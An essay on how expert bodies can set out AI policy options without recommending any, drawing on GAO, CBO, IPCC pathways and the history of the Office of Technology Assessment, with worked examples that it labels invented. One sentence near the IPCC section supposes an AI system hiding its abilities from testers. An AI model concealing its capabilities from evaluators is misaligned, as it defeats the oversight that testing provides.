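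Even a good objective should be provisional. The team can publish it at the start, invite objections and reconsider it after gathering the evidence. GAO allows teams to refine an objective during the design stage and to have more than one if the subject is complex. Having several is useful when people disagree about what matters, because the team can show which options serve each objective without first combining them.

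**The options come only from the people consulted.** AI developers know a lot about testing models, but they are likely to suggest arrangements similar to their current ones. Professional testers will probably suggest more testing. GAO advises teams to ask experts which other experts to approach, which is an efficient way to find specialists but may keep a team within one circle of people who know each other.

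An open call can bring in more options. The body publishes its objective and asks anyone with a proposal to state who would act, what they would do and which part of the problem it would reduce. GAO similarly mentions a dedicated email address or crowdsourcing as ways to collect views. Open calls favour organised groups with time to reply, so the body should count identical proposals as one option. It should also approach people who are unlikely to write in, such as workers whose jobs a rule would change.

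Some useful options may have no sponsor. To find them, the team can check its list against a fixed set of policy types. Applying this check to GAO's environmental options shows what it can add.

| Type of policy | In GAO's summary? | An option that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No new action | Yes | – |
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | – |
| Compulsory disclosure | No | Require large developers to publish their yearly energy and water use |
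| Research funding | Only as general encouragement | Fund research on models that use less electricity |
| Taxes and charges | No | Charge data centres more for water during droughts |
| Binding standards | No | Set a minimum energy efficiency for new data centres |
| Government purchasing | No | Buy AI services only from companies that report their energy use |

The check makes the team notice any gap in the table and decide what to do about it. There may be a good reason to leave out a tax or a binding standard. The check works best if the body adopts the set of policy types before it knows the subject of the assessment, because a team that writes its own set could leave out whatever it dislikes.

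**Extreme options make the middle one look sensible.** Whoever draws up the list can therefore steer readers towards an option by placing it between two extremes. For example, if a list contains a ban on all new AI models, outside testing of the most capable ones and the repeal of every existing AI rule, many readers will choose testing because it looks like a compromise, even if it would do little.

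Removing every option that looks extreme would create a different bias, because some people sincerely want a ban and others want no rules. A better test is to write the conditional statement that would make each option the best choice. For the ban, it might read "if the aim is to avoid any risk of a catastrophe from new models, regardless of the benefits lost, a ban serves that aim better than testing". Some people hold that aim, so the ban should stay on the list. An option is probably padding if the team can't name a real group whose aim it would serve best.

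The test doesn't guarantee a balanced list, because a team could still include one strict rule and five mild ones. The team can reduce this problem by asking each option's supporters to correct its description. A supporter of a ban would probably point out that it could apply only above a certain level of capability, which is much more plausible than banning everything.

**The options are too vague to compare.** One analyst could read GAO's option to "encourage innovation" as a speech by a minister and another as a billion-dollar research fund, so neither could check the other's cost estimate. The options are vague partly because GAO addresses policymakers in general. This avoids telling a particular agency what to do, but it also leaves open who would pay for the action and whether they have the legal power to take it.

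Each option should therefore name who would act, what they would do, whom it would affect, when it would start and what would happen to anyone who did not comply. A specific version of the reporting option might be:

> Congress could require companies that train AI models above a set size to report their yearly energy and water use to the Department of Energy, starting in 2028, with fines for late or false reports.

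When a mandatory reporting rule is described in detail, analysts can ask how many companies it would cover and what reporting would cost them. But if it is the only detailed option, readers may think the expert body prefers it. Describing a voluntary version in equal detail would reduce that risk and also show readers what the mandatory rule's fines might add.

Combining several decisions into one policy option makes the individual decisions harder to see. A rule for outside testing, for example, involves at least three: which models to test, who tests them and whether to publish the results. If each decision has two possible answers, there are eight possible rules, or nine options including the status quo. Five such decisions would give 33 options, which is too many for most readers.

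An expert body might present only one package, such as testing the most capable models and keeping the results confidential, and compare it with having no rule. A minister who wants testing but dislikes secrecy then has to accept or reject the whole package. She can't tell from this comparison whether publishing the results would improve the rule or lead companies to hide problems from the testers.

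The body could instead describe one basic rule and then several versions, each with one feature changed. With three decisions, this would mean five options (the basic rule, three versions of it and the status quo) instead of nine. With five decisions, it would mean seven instead of 33. This method can miss combinations that matter. For example, private testers who hope for more work from a developer may be less strict, especially if nobody will see their results. If the team expects two features to affect each other in this way, it should add a version that changes both.

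The body should also keep a public record of every option it considered and dropped, with the reason for each. GAO already tells its teams to document areas they have left out of scope. A separate entry for each excluded option would let readers challenge a particular decision, and the entries can go in a short annex even when the main list has to stay short.

A team has good reason to leave an option off the list if it falls outside the body's mandate, repeats another option or remains too vague even after the team has asked whoever proposed it for details. Political unrealism is a weaker reason, because elected politicians can judge that for themselves, and an unrealistic proposal may become realistic after an accident. A lack of evidence that an option works is also a poor reason in a new field. Governments have tried few AI policies, so excluding the untested ones would leave a list of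 things they already do. It is fairer to include a serious untested option and say that nobody knows its effect.

### Whether the International AI Safety Report contains options

A list of policy options needs an objective, several actions that a named kind of policymaker could take to achieve it, and the status quo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't contain a list by this standard. It has a chapter on risk management, which covers technical and institutional challenges, current practices, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient, but it doesn't present these measures as alternatives a government might choose between.

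A practice can easily be mistaken for a policy option. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that it highlights "practical approaches" such as model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. A government official could reasonably read this as a list of policy options. But the list doesn't specify whether a government would require the evaluations, pay for them or leave them to companies, and these policies would have very different effects.

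The report does contain much of the material for a proper list. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. With an objective such as making developers manage severe risks more reliably, someone else could turn this into options:

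- **Status quo:** companies continue to decide whether to publish a framework and what to put in it, except where existing law requires one.
- **Compulsory publication:** a government requires developers of the most capable models to publish a framework and report any changes to it.
- **Publication with outside checks:** the government also requires an approved auditor to report each year on whether the developer has followed its framework.
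- **Purchasing rule:** government departments buy AI only from developers that publish a framework, but other customers can buy from anyone.

Bengio and colleagues could have written any of these without recommending anything. They would still have gone beyond describing existing practice, since they would have had to choose an objective and decide which alternatives to include. If governments draw up the list instead, each can fit the options to its own laws. But a ministry that does this in private doesn't have to tell anyone what it left out. It will also tend to miss untried policies if it works only from practices in the report, so it would need an open call or a check against policy types as well.

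## Estimating and presenting what each option would do

A government with a list of policy options needs to know what each one would achieve and cost. Analysts can set out their estimates in a consequence table, which has one row for each option, one column for each effect and no total score. Converse and Thompson describe it as a matrix of predictions, one for each pairing of an option with an objective. For outside testing of AI models, the columns might cover serious incidents avoided, costs to developers, weeks of delay and the risk that someone steals a model.

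The table has no total because its columns use different units. To add incidents to weeks of delay, someone would first have to decide how many weeks of delay avoiding one incident is worth, and that weighting is a value judgment.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Option A requires outside tests of the most capable AI models, option B requires them for many more models, and option C pays developers to arrange their own tests.

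| Option | Units of harm avoided | Units of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 25 |
| C | 35 | 12 |

One option dominates another if it is no worse on any effect and better on at least one. Option A dominates option C because it avoids more harm and costs less. A government that cares only about these two effects has no reason to choose C, however it weighs them.

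None of the other three options dominates another, so the choice among them depends on *v*, the amount a government would pay, in units of cost, to avoid one unit of harm. The net benefit of an option is the harm it avoids multiplied by *v*, minus its cost. A is better than the status quo when 40*v* − 10 is more than zero, so *v* must be above 0.25. B is better than A when 60*v* − 25 is more than 40*v* − 10, so *v* must be above 0.75.

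| Value of avoiding a unit of harm | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Status quo |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | A |
| Above 0.75 | B |

The thresholds 0.25 and 0.75 are switching values, the values of *v* at which the preferred option changes. Dividing the extra cost of the more expensive option by the extra harm it avoids gives the threshold between two options. Moving from A to B costs 15 more and avoids 20 more in harm, so the threshold is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. An assessment body can publish the thresholds and let each government supply its own *v*, much as it can publish a probability and let each government decide how high a probability would justify delaying a model.

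Switching values also show when an uncertain estimate matters. Suppose B might avoid only 45 units of harm instead of 60. At 45, it would avoid only 5 more than A for the same extra cost of 15, so the switching value would rise from 0.75 to 3. A government with a *v* below 0.75 would reject B on either estimate, and one with a *v* above 3 would choose B on either. Better evidence about B would therefore help only governments with a *v* between 0.75 and 3. If B avoided 40 units or fewer, A would dominate it and no value of *v* could justify choosing B.

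HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guidance on comparing spending and regulatory proposals, tells analysts to calculate switching values at least for the option they prefer. For a benefit they can't price, such as national security, analysts can work out how much it would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then say whether it is likely to be worth that much. An assessment body that makes no recommendations can use the same calculation but should let its readers judge whether that value is likely and choose a preferred option.

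Dominance depends on which effects the table includes and how certain the estimates are. C might protect trade secrets better than A, and if the table had a column for this, a government that cared about it could reasonably choose C. And if C might avoid 45 units of harm, A is no longer certain to be better on both effects. Keeping C in the published table, with a note on why it looks worse, is therefore safer than deleting the row.

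### How a total score can mislead

Some analysts rescale each column so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100, then add the columns with equal weights. This method involves a value judgment, although it looks neutral. In the invented example, it would count 60 units of harm avoided as equal to 25 units of cost saved, which sets *v* at about 0.42 and ranks A first.

Suppose an option D is added that avoids 65 units of harm at a cost of 100. D is poor value for most governments, but it widens the range of costs, so that 65 units of harm avoided now count for as much as 100 units of cost. The implied *v* rises to about 1.54, and B overtakes A even though nothing about either option has changed. Anyone who wanted B to win could therefore add an expensive option that nobody would choose.

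Ranking options by their ratio of benefits to costs can put the option with the largest net benefit last. If *v* is 1, A gives benefits of 4 for each unit of cost, C gives 2.9 and B gives 2.4. B ranks last, although it has the largest net benefit (35, against 30 for A and 23 for C). It ranks below even C, which no government in the example should choose. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision-makers continued to place too much emphasis on these ratios. The ministry now tells analysts not to reject a proposal just because its ratio is below some fixed number, since important benefits may have no price.

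But leaving out the total puts more work on the reader. IPBES's *Consequence Tables*, a guide from the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, warns that a table with more than two or three objectives or options places heavy demands on people, who may then overlook an easy gain. A table on AI testing with nine options and eight effects would contain 72 estimates, and a minister would probably look at only a handful.

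Gude, Zimmerman and colleagues suggest ways to simplify such a choice. Analysts can remove dominated options, and then any effect on which all the remaining options do equally well, without knowing what the decision-maker values. A third method, the even swap, depends on the decision-maker's values. Suppose one option delays models by four weeks and another by two. An analyst asks the minister how much extra cost she would accept to cut the longer delay to two weeks, and adds that amount to the first option's cost. Both options now have the same delay, so she can ignore delay when comparing them. An assessment body can't make the swap for her because the amount is her value judgement.

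A government doesn't need to settle on an exact weight, though. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews methods for comparing options when a decision-maker can say only roughly how much each effect matters. In the invented example, ministers who couldn't agree on *v* might still agree that it was at least 0.3, which would rule out the status quo. If they also agreed that it was below 0.7, only A would remain.

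### Values inside the estimates

Publishing thresholds keeps one value judgement out of the table. Others can enter earlier, when analysts estimate the numbers in its cells.

Discounting means counting a benefit or cost for less the later it arrives. HM Treasury's guidance uses a rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, falling in later decades, but only 1.5% for effects on life and health. One usual reason for discounting is that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The Treasury doesn't apply this reason to health, because an extra year of life won't matter less to someone richer.

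The choice of discount rate can change which option is preferred. Suppose a government pays for option A or B now and avoids all the harm 20 years later.

| Annual discount rate on the harm avoided | A becomes better than the status quo | B becomes better than A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | *v* above 0.25 | *v* above 0.75 |
| 1.5% | *v* above 0.34 | *v* above 1.01 |
| 3.5% | *v* above 0.50 | *v* above 1.49 |

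A government with a *v* of 0.4 should choose A at the two lower rates and do nothing at 3.5%. So analysts would have to decide whether a cyberattack on hospitals counts as harm to health or as an economic loss, and their answer could determine the policy. The official rate is also in dispute. After several stakeholders raised concerns, HM Treasury (2025) promised an independent review of its approach. It published the conclusions on 30 June 2026, after the edition of the guidance that contains these rates had come out. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (2026) describes the purpose as a fair assessment of long-term benefits.

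The period that analysts study can matter more than the rate. HM Treasury's standard period for a regulation is 10 years, so an AI rule whose main benefit was preventing a disaster in year 15 would appear to have costs and hardly any benefit. The ministry lets analysts agree a longer period for some proposals, including research programmes and measures against climate change, but they have to ask. Under the guidance, analysts also normally count only effects on UK residents, which is a natural choice for a national treasury. If a British testing rule stopped a dangerous model, the analysis would therefore leave out the benefits to people in many other countries.

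Putting a price on a life has a similar effect. Suppose that in the invented example a unit of harm is one death and a unit of cost is £10 million. The switching values are then £2.5 million and £7.5 million per death avoided. The status quo would be best at a price of £2 million per life, A at £5 million, and B at £10 million. If analysts published only the net benefits, few readers would notice that the ranking depended on the price they had used.

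Economists usually derive such prices from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. They infer this from behaviour, such as how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, or ask people in surveys. HM Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, but the UK health department uses surveys to value health outcomes because health has no ordinary market price. Richer people can pay more to reduce a risk, so using these prices requires a moral choice about whether their lives should count for more. Most governments choose to use one average price for everyone.

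Who pays matters as well as how much. An extra £1,000 makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one, so HM Treasury lets analysts multiply gains and losses by a welfare weight:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

A group with half the national median income has a weight of about 2.5, and a group with twice the median has a weight of about 0.4. If option A's 10 units of cost fell on the poorer group, A would need a *v* above 0.62 to be better than the status quo, compared with 0.10 if they fell on the richer group. The exponent of 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. The formula also assumes that a government ought to care equally about everyone's wellbeing, which that evidence can't show. HM Treasury sensibly requires analysts to print the unweighted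 figures beside the weighted ones.

Relying on averages is perhaps the most serious problem in presenting the effects of AI policies. For example, one hypothetical policy might always leave 20 units of harm, while another leaves 10 units in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,010 units in the remaining case. Both average 20 units, so a table of averages would show no difference between them.

Adding a range may make the comparison worse. Analysts often express a bad outcome as the level that harm has a 90% chance of staying below. That level is 20 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so the second looks safer even though it risks a catastrophe. HM Treasury acknowledges that such measures often miss rare, extreme outcomes such as a pandemic. A separate column showing the chance of a catastrophe and its likely size would solve this. Readers could then decide whether to treat one disaster as worse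 than many small losses of the same total size.

### Comparing options when the probabilities are in dispute

A column for catastrophe is hard to fill in if experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred. Robust decision making lets analysts compare options without first settling that disagreement. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for options that do acceptably well across many possible futures, instead of the option that does best in the most likely one.

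Analysts begin by listing the options, the uncertain factors and the measures of success. They build a computer model that links these, then run every option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They search the results for the conditions under which each option fails, redesign the options with those conditions in mind, and run the model again. The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, where forecasts of rainfall and water demand differed widely.

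This invented example uses the same options A and B, with *v* set at 1, and three futures. In the first, the rules work as expected. In the second, developers avoid A by releasing models just below the threshold for compulsory testing. In the third, there turns out to be little harm to prevent. The table gives each option's net benefit in each future, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how far the option falls short of the best result for that future.

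| Option | Rules work | Developers avoid A | Little harm to prevent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 (35) | 0 (25) | 0 (0) | 35 |
| A | 30 (5) | 0 (25) | −5 (5) | 25 |
| B | 35 (0) | 25 (0) | −17 (17) | 17 |
| Start with A, move to B if developers avoid it | 30 (5) | 20 (5) | −5 (5) | 5 |

Option A does well unless developers evade it. Analysts might learn this before anyone agrees on how likely evasion is, and it suggests the fourth option, which starts with the cheaper rule and tightens it if monitoring shows a problem. This option isn't the best in any of the three futures, but it never does badly. A government confident that the rules would work would still do slightly better with B.

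The method still depends on value judgements. Someone chose a *v* of 1, and choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest reflects a caution that a government need not share. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they had left out the one in which developers avoid A, A's largest regret would have been only 5, and there would have been no reason to design the fourth option. The columns also don't show how likely each future is. B does best in two of the three futures, but this doesn't mean it has a two-thirds chance of being best, since the analysts could have listed ten versions of the third future.

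Robust decision making also needs a credible model of how each option works. Engineers understand rivers and reservoirs fairly well, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI developers respond to regulation, and running a poor model thousands of times doesn't make it more accurate. For AI, searching for conditions in which a rule would fail is probably more useful at present than the model's numerical estimates.

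### Costed options for the US budget

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress, has long published estimates of this kind. Its *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) sets out 76 ways to cut spending or raise revenue, drawn from earlier bills, presidents' budgets, congressional offices, agencies and private groups. CBO says that it makes no recommendations, and that including or omitting an option implies neither approval nor disapproval.

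| Option | Estimated saving, 2025 to 2034 |
|---|---|
| Stop building Ford class aircraft carriers | $15 billion |
| Increase taxes on tobacco | $51 billion |
| Raise the corporate tax rate by 1 percentage point | $136 billion |
| Tax greenhouse gas emissions | $645 billion to $919 billion |
| Reduce the defence department's annual budget | $959 billion |
| Introduce a 5% value-added tax | $2,180 billion to $3,380 billion |

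The list mixes ideas that appeal to the left with others that appeal to the right, and CBO treats them all alike. It defines the status quo as a projection of what would happen under current law and measures each option against that. CBO allows for changes in behaviour, such as people buying fewer cigarettes when the tax goes up, but by convention it assumes that an option won't change the overall size of the economy. Its estimates also leave out the interest the government would save by borrowing less. CBO calculates that a $50 billion cut in the deficit in 2025 would save about $19 billion in interest from 2026 to 2034.

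CBO can do this partly because Congress has already given it an aim. Every option reduces the deficit, and the summary table has a single column for how much, which makes it a weak guide to any other aim. The table lists the revenue from a tax on greenhouse gases and the savings from ending the aircraft carriers, but not what the tax would do for the climate or what the navy would lose. Sorting the options by savings would rank them by one value alone, and CBO warns that the list is not a ranking of priorities.

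The savings from different options can't be added up either, because the options can overlap. One option would eliminate or limit itemised tax deductions, and another would limit the deduction for charitable giving. A government that abolished itemised deductions would save little more by also limiting the charitable one. AI rules would interact in the same way. A developer already required to accept outside testers might change little if a second law required it to publish its safety plans.

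Other organisations supply the arguments that CBO leaves out. The Concord Coalition (2025), which campaigns for lower deficits, uses many of CBO's options in a budget exercise and gives arguments for and against each. Estimates like CBO's go out of date quickly, however. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group, notes in *CBO's Revenue Savings Options* that after a major budget law in 2025, some of the options no longer apply as written and others would save very different amounts.

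An AI body could easily copy CBO's format but would find the estimates much harder to produce. CBO has decades of tax and spending records and measures most results in dollars. Even so, its main table gives a single figure for many options with no margin of error, and most of its ranges reflect different versions of a policy rather than uncertainty about the estimate. The tobacco figure is probably quite reliable, but an equally neat figure for the harm that an AI testing rule would prevent would overstate how much anyone knows.

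### Carbon removal in the IPCC's pathways

The IPCC assesses pathways, which are accounts of how the world could meet a climate target. Research groups produce them with computer models of the economy, energy, land use and the climate. A typical model calculates the cheapest way to meet the target, given the modellers' assumptions about costs and technology. In the IPCC's 2014 report on limiting emissions, most of the pathways likely to keep warming below 2 °C depended on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

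In the pathways, much of this removal came from growing crops that absorb carbon dioxide, burning them in power stations, and capturing the gas and storing it underground. Nobody had done this at anything close to that scale, and it could require huge areas of farmland.

The models included carbon removal partly because of their assumptions. Many allowed the world to exceed its emissions limit for a time and remove the excess before 2100. They also discounted future costs, often at about 5% a year. At that rate, a cost in 50 years counts for 9% of the same cost today, compared with 37% at a rate of 2%, so the higher rate makes removing carbon later look cheaper. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling and colleagues, 2019) found that lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced net carbon removal over the century by about 300 billion tonnes.

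In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal a high-stakes gamble. If the technology failed to work at scale, people later in the century would live with the extra warming despite having no part in the decision. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in *The politics of anticipation* (2018) that the pathways helped make carbon removal look like a normal and necessary part of climate policy before the public had debated it. On this view, the models made slower initial emissions cuts look compatible with the target, and governments then negotiated with that possibility in mind.

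Modellers reply that a pathway describes what meeting a target would involve if certain assumptions held, and is not a forecast or a recommendation. They also say that much of the need for removal comes from the target itself, because governments had set a strict limit after decades of rising emissions. The 2014 report did examine what would happen without the technology. Many models couldn't meet the target, and in those that could, the typical cost more than doubled. The IPCC also stated that the availability and scale of carbon removal were uncertain.

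Later work supported the modellers' view that some carbon removal was hard to avoid, but also the critics' view that the earlier pathways had covered too narrow a range of choices. *Alternative pathways to the 1.5 °C target reduce the need for negative emission technologies* (Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, 2018) modelled changes such as eating less meat and switching to electricity faster, which considerably reduced the need for removal but did not eliminate it. The IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming, published the same year, included a pathway that used much less energy and avoided combining energy crops with carbon storage, though it still relied on planting trees. This broader set of pathways reached the IPCC's readers only after governments had agreed the Paris targets in 2015.

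The modellers had published their assumptions, but this was not enough, because few ministers will trace a land-use estimate back to a discount rate. An AI body that used models to compare options could run each model with and without its most doubtful assumption and print both results in the summary. If a testing rule looks good only because the model assumes that testers can detect an AI system hiding its abilities, readers need to see how the rule performs when testers can't.

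### How far this works for AI policy

In its July 2026 report, the UN panel counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics and voluntary promises. It finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some instruments include no means of measurement, and others track only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. The panel calls the evidence that the instruments work "thin" and warns that governance could become symbolic without better measurement.

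Evidence on the effects of AI policies is thin, so most cells in a consequence table on AI would contain a judgement instead of a measurement. Existing studies mostly measure whether companies complied, which is only indirect evidence of whether anyone was safer. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that the policies fail.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023 onward, using only what the companies had disclosed. On average, companies earned just over half of the available points overall, but only 17% of those for protecting models from theft. A low score could mean that a company did little or that it kept its security measures private. The scores also can't show what the promises achieved, because the companies might have done the same things without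 them.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law leaves employers considerable room to decide whether their software is covered, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer, which was the law's purpose.

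Stronger evidence comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was briefly unavailable in the spring of 2023 after the data protection authority acted against it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Because the study has a comparison group, it gives good grounds for concluding that the restriction caused the disruption. But it did not measure any gain in privacy, and a sudden national block is very different from a testing rule that companies can prepare for.

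With evidence like this, an AI body could fill in a consequence table in words. For the options on developers' safety frameworks in the previous section, it might look like this:

| Option | How it could reduce severe risks | How it could disappoint | What would show whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Developers improve their frameworks under pressure from customers and the public | A developer relaxes its framework to keep up with a rival | Changes to frameworks over time, and the reasons for them |
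| Compulsory publication | Outsiders notice weak or missing precautions | Developers write vaguer promises that are easier to keep | Whether frameworks become more specific after the law starts |
| Publication with outside checks | Auditors find promises that a developer has not kept | Auditors who want repeat business go easy on developers | Problems that auditors find and developers then fix |
| Purchasing rule | Developers that want government contracts adopt a framework | Developers with few government customers ignore it | Differences between developers that do and don't sell to government |

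This table doesn't estimate harm avoided, so analysts can't use it to calculate switching values in the usual way. They can still work out how effective a rule would have to be to justify its cost. In an invented example, outside checks cost £50 million a year and a government would pay £5 billion to avoid one severe incident. The checks are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of such an incident by at least one percentage point.

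A minister can use that number even though nobody knows the true effect. If experts thought the yearly chance of an incident was only 0.5% without the checks, no set of checks could achieve the required reduction, and a government would have to value avoiding an incident much more highly to justify the cost. If they thought it was 10%, the checks would have to prevent only one incident in ten. Experts who disagreed about the chance could each see what their own estimate implied.

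Governments can also design rules in ways that produce better evidence. HM Treasury recommends pilots and evaluations of earlier policies to reduce uncertainty. A government could apply a reporting rule to some developers a year before others, or record how developers behave before the rule begins. There are only a few leading AI developers, so even a well-designed comparison would give rough results. Severe incidents are too rare to use as a measure, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as how many serious flaws testers find before a model's release and how quickly the developer fixes them.

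## What decision-makers do with reports that recommend nothing

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress policy options without recommendations for most of its existence, and Congress closed it in 1995. Its history is a good test of whether politicians use such reports and whether refusing to recommend protects the people who write them.

### How OTA kept out of the decision

When the House debated creating the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, some members feared that it would make policy in their place, as Kunkle recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995). Marvin Esch, a Republican who supported the bill, assured them that the office was "not intended to make recommendations as to what course the Congress should follow".

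Lawmakers wanted to keep the president out of the governance of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The original bill let the president appoint four members of its governing board. The final law gave every voting seat to Congress, with three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, OTA also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and the board then had to approve the work. The board also reviewed the final report before its release, according to Graves's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018).

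OTA's first assessment, on generic drugs, did make recommendations. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says the agency soon thought this was probably a mistake and never did it again.

Leaving out recommendations wasn't enough to make OTA look neutral. In its early years, several board members placed their own staff in the office. The first director resigned in 1977, and a Republican board member quit a week later, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned OTA into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to control it. The next director, Russell Peterson, ended these appointments and insisted on choosing his own staff.

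Peterson then tried to let OTA choose more of its own subjects, and drew up a list of long-term topics with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Committee chairs on the board thought the list would displace the studies they wanted, and he left after less than 18 months. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, went back to answering committees' requests and refused to endorse legislation. This worked well for a time. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 study by two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal. The study found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided "taking firm stands on policy issues".

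### What Congress did with the options

An OTA report typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. Committee staff read the reports more often than members did, so OTA also produced one-page summaries. One representative asked for the page to be double-spaced, and a senator asked Gibbons whether the summaries could fit on an index card.

The clearest link between a report and a law concerns the polygraph, or lie detector. In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA how well polygraphs worked. OTA reviewed the research and found no scientific support for using them to screen staff for security. In criminal investigations they detected deception better than chance, but their error rates could be considerable. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, and The New Atlantis attributes the law in large part to OTA's findings. Because the law matches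 the finding, this is stronger evidence of the report's influence than a mention in a speech would be, although Congress might have acted in those five years anyway.

In 1994, OTA reported to Congress on a plan by the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. OTA judged the upgrade sound but thought the agency hadn't worked out clearly enough how the computers would improve its service. Congress worked from the options in the report and saved several hundred million dollars. OTA cost about $20 million a year, so the savings from this one report may have paid for more than a decade of its work.

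Other effects are harder to trace. Former staff say OTA sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill or do nothing, which leaves no law as evidence of its influence. Many reports had little effect.

Some members of Congress wanted more direct help. One leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead of "a list of policy options". But Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2006 testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service that many members don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of their options, with the case for and against each. Issues in Science and Technology's *Filling the Policy Vacuum Created by OTA's Demise* defends OTA's approach, arguing that it brought the competing interests into the open and invited them to challenge one another.

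The congressman may have complained because he wanted OTA to choose for him, which it couldn't do without taking sides. But he may instead have found the options too bland to be useful. OTA could have improved them without recommending any, for instance by saying which option would suit a member who cared most about cost. OTA evidently thought its policy analysis could be better, since it had staff review 18 of its own reports in 1993.

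Kunkle makes a different criticism, that OTA earned its reputation for fairness partly by dodging controversial subjects and so risked "becoming invisible". An expert body can assess even very divisive political questions without making recommendations, but OTA's experience with missile defence shows why it might prefer to avoid them.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The next year OTA published a background paper on it by the physicist Ashton Carter, without its usual advisory panel. Carter concluded that the chance of the defence working as promised was so small that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". The chance of success is a technical finding, but whether to base policy on a small chance is partly a value judgement.

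The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political aim of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's fuller reports in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic, and Republicans resented them too. Blair, who worked at OTA at the time, says the question was whether the system would work, and the evidence was clear that the original plan wouldn't. More careful wording probably wouldn't have satisfied the White House, but it would have made the charge of advocacy harder to support.

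### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994, promising to cut government, starting with Congress itself. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Participants and historians have given four main reasons for the closure.

**Budget cutting.** The money can't have mattered much, since OTA's $20 million was about one dollar in every 75,000 that the federal government spent. But closing OTA let Republicans say that they had abolished a whole agency, and Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". The best evidence that the symbolism mattered comes from David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, whose colleagues had accused OTA of bias a decade earlier. Mason told a House committee in 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work", but he still wanted to abolish it because he thought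 cutting Congress's own functions would make other cuts easier. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that OTA was the first of several agencies that congressional Republicans wanted to eliminate, including the Commerce Department.

**Perceived bias.** The New Atlantis reports that many Republicans privately thought OTA too liberal, but they seldom gave this reason in public, so the public record probably understates it. Capitol Hill Citizen's *Bring back the OTA* (2025) quotes two journalists who wrote that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, "particularly despised" the office. But OTA had won over prominent conservatives, including Senator Orrin Hatch, who had earlier attacked Peterson over his list of topics. Blair doubts that the missile defence reports were the main cause. Perceived bias may partly explain why Republican leaders targeted OTA, but it doesn't explain why so few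 people opposed them.

OTA was slow. Each Congress lasts two years, so a study requested at the start could arrive when the members were about to leave. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, said OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Former staff reply that they worked on slow problems, which they compared to termites in the basement, and that Congress would have to return to these repeatedly. Slowness was a real fault, but Congress kept asking for reports from the National Academies, a private non-profit body that also advises the government on science, even though these often took longer. The Academies' committees usually had to agree on specific recommendations.

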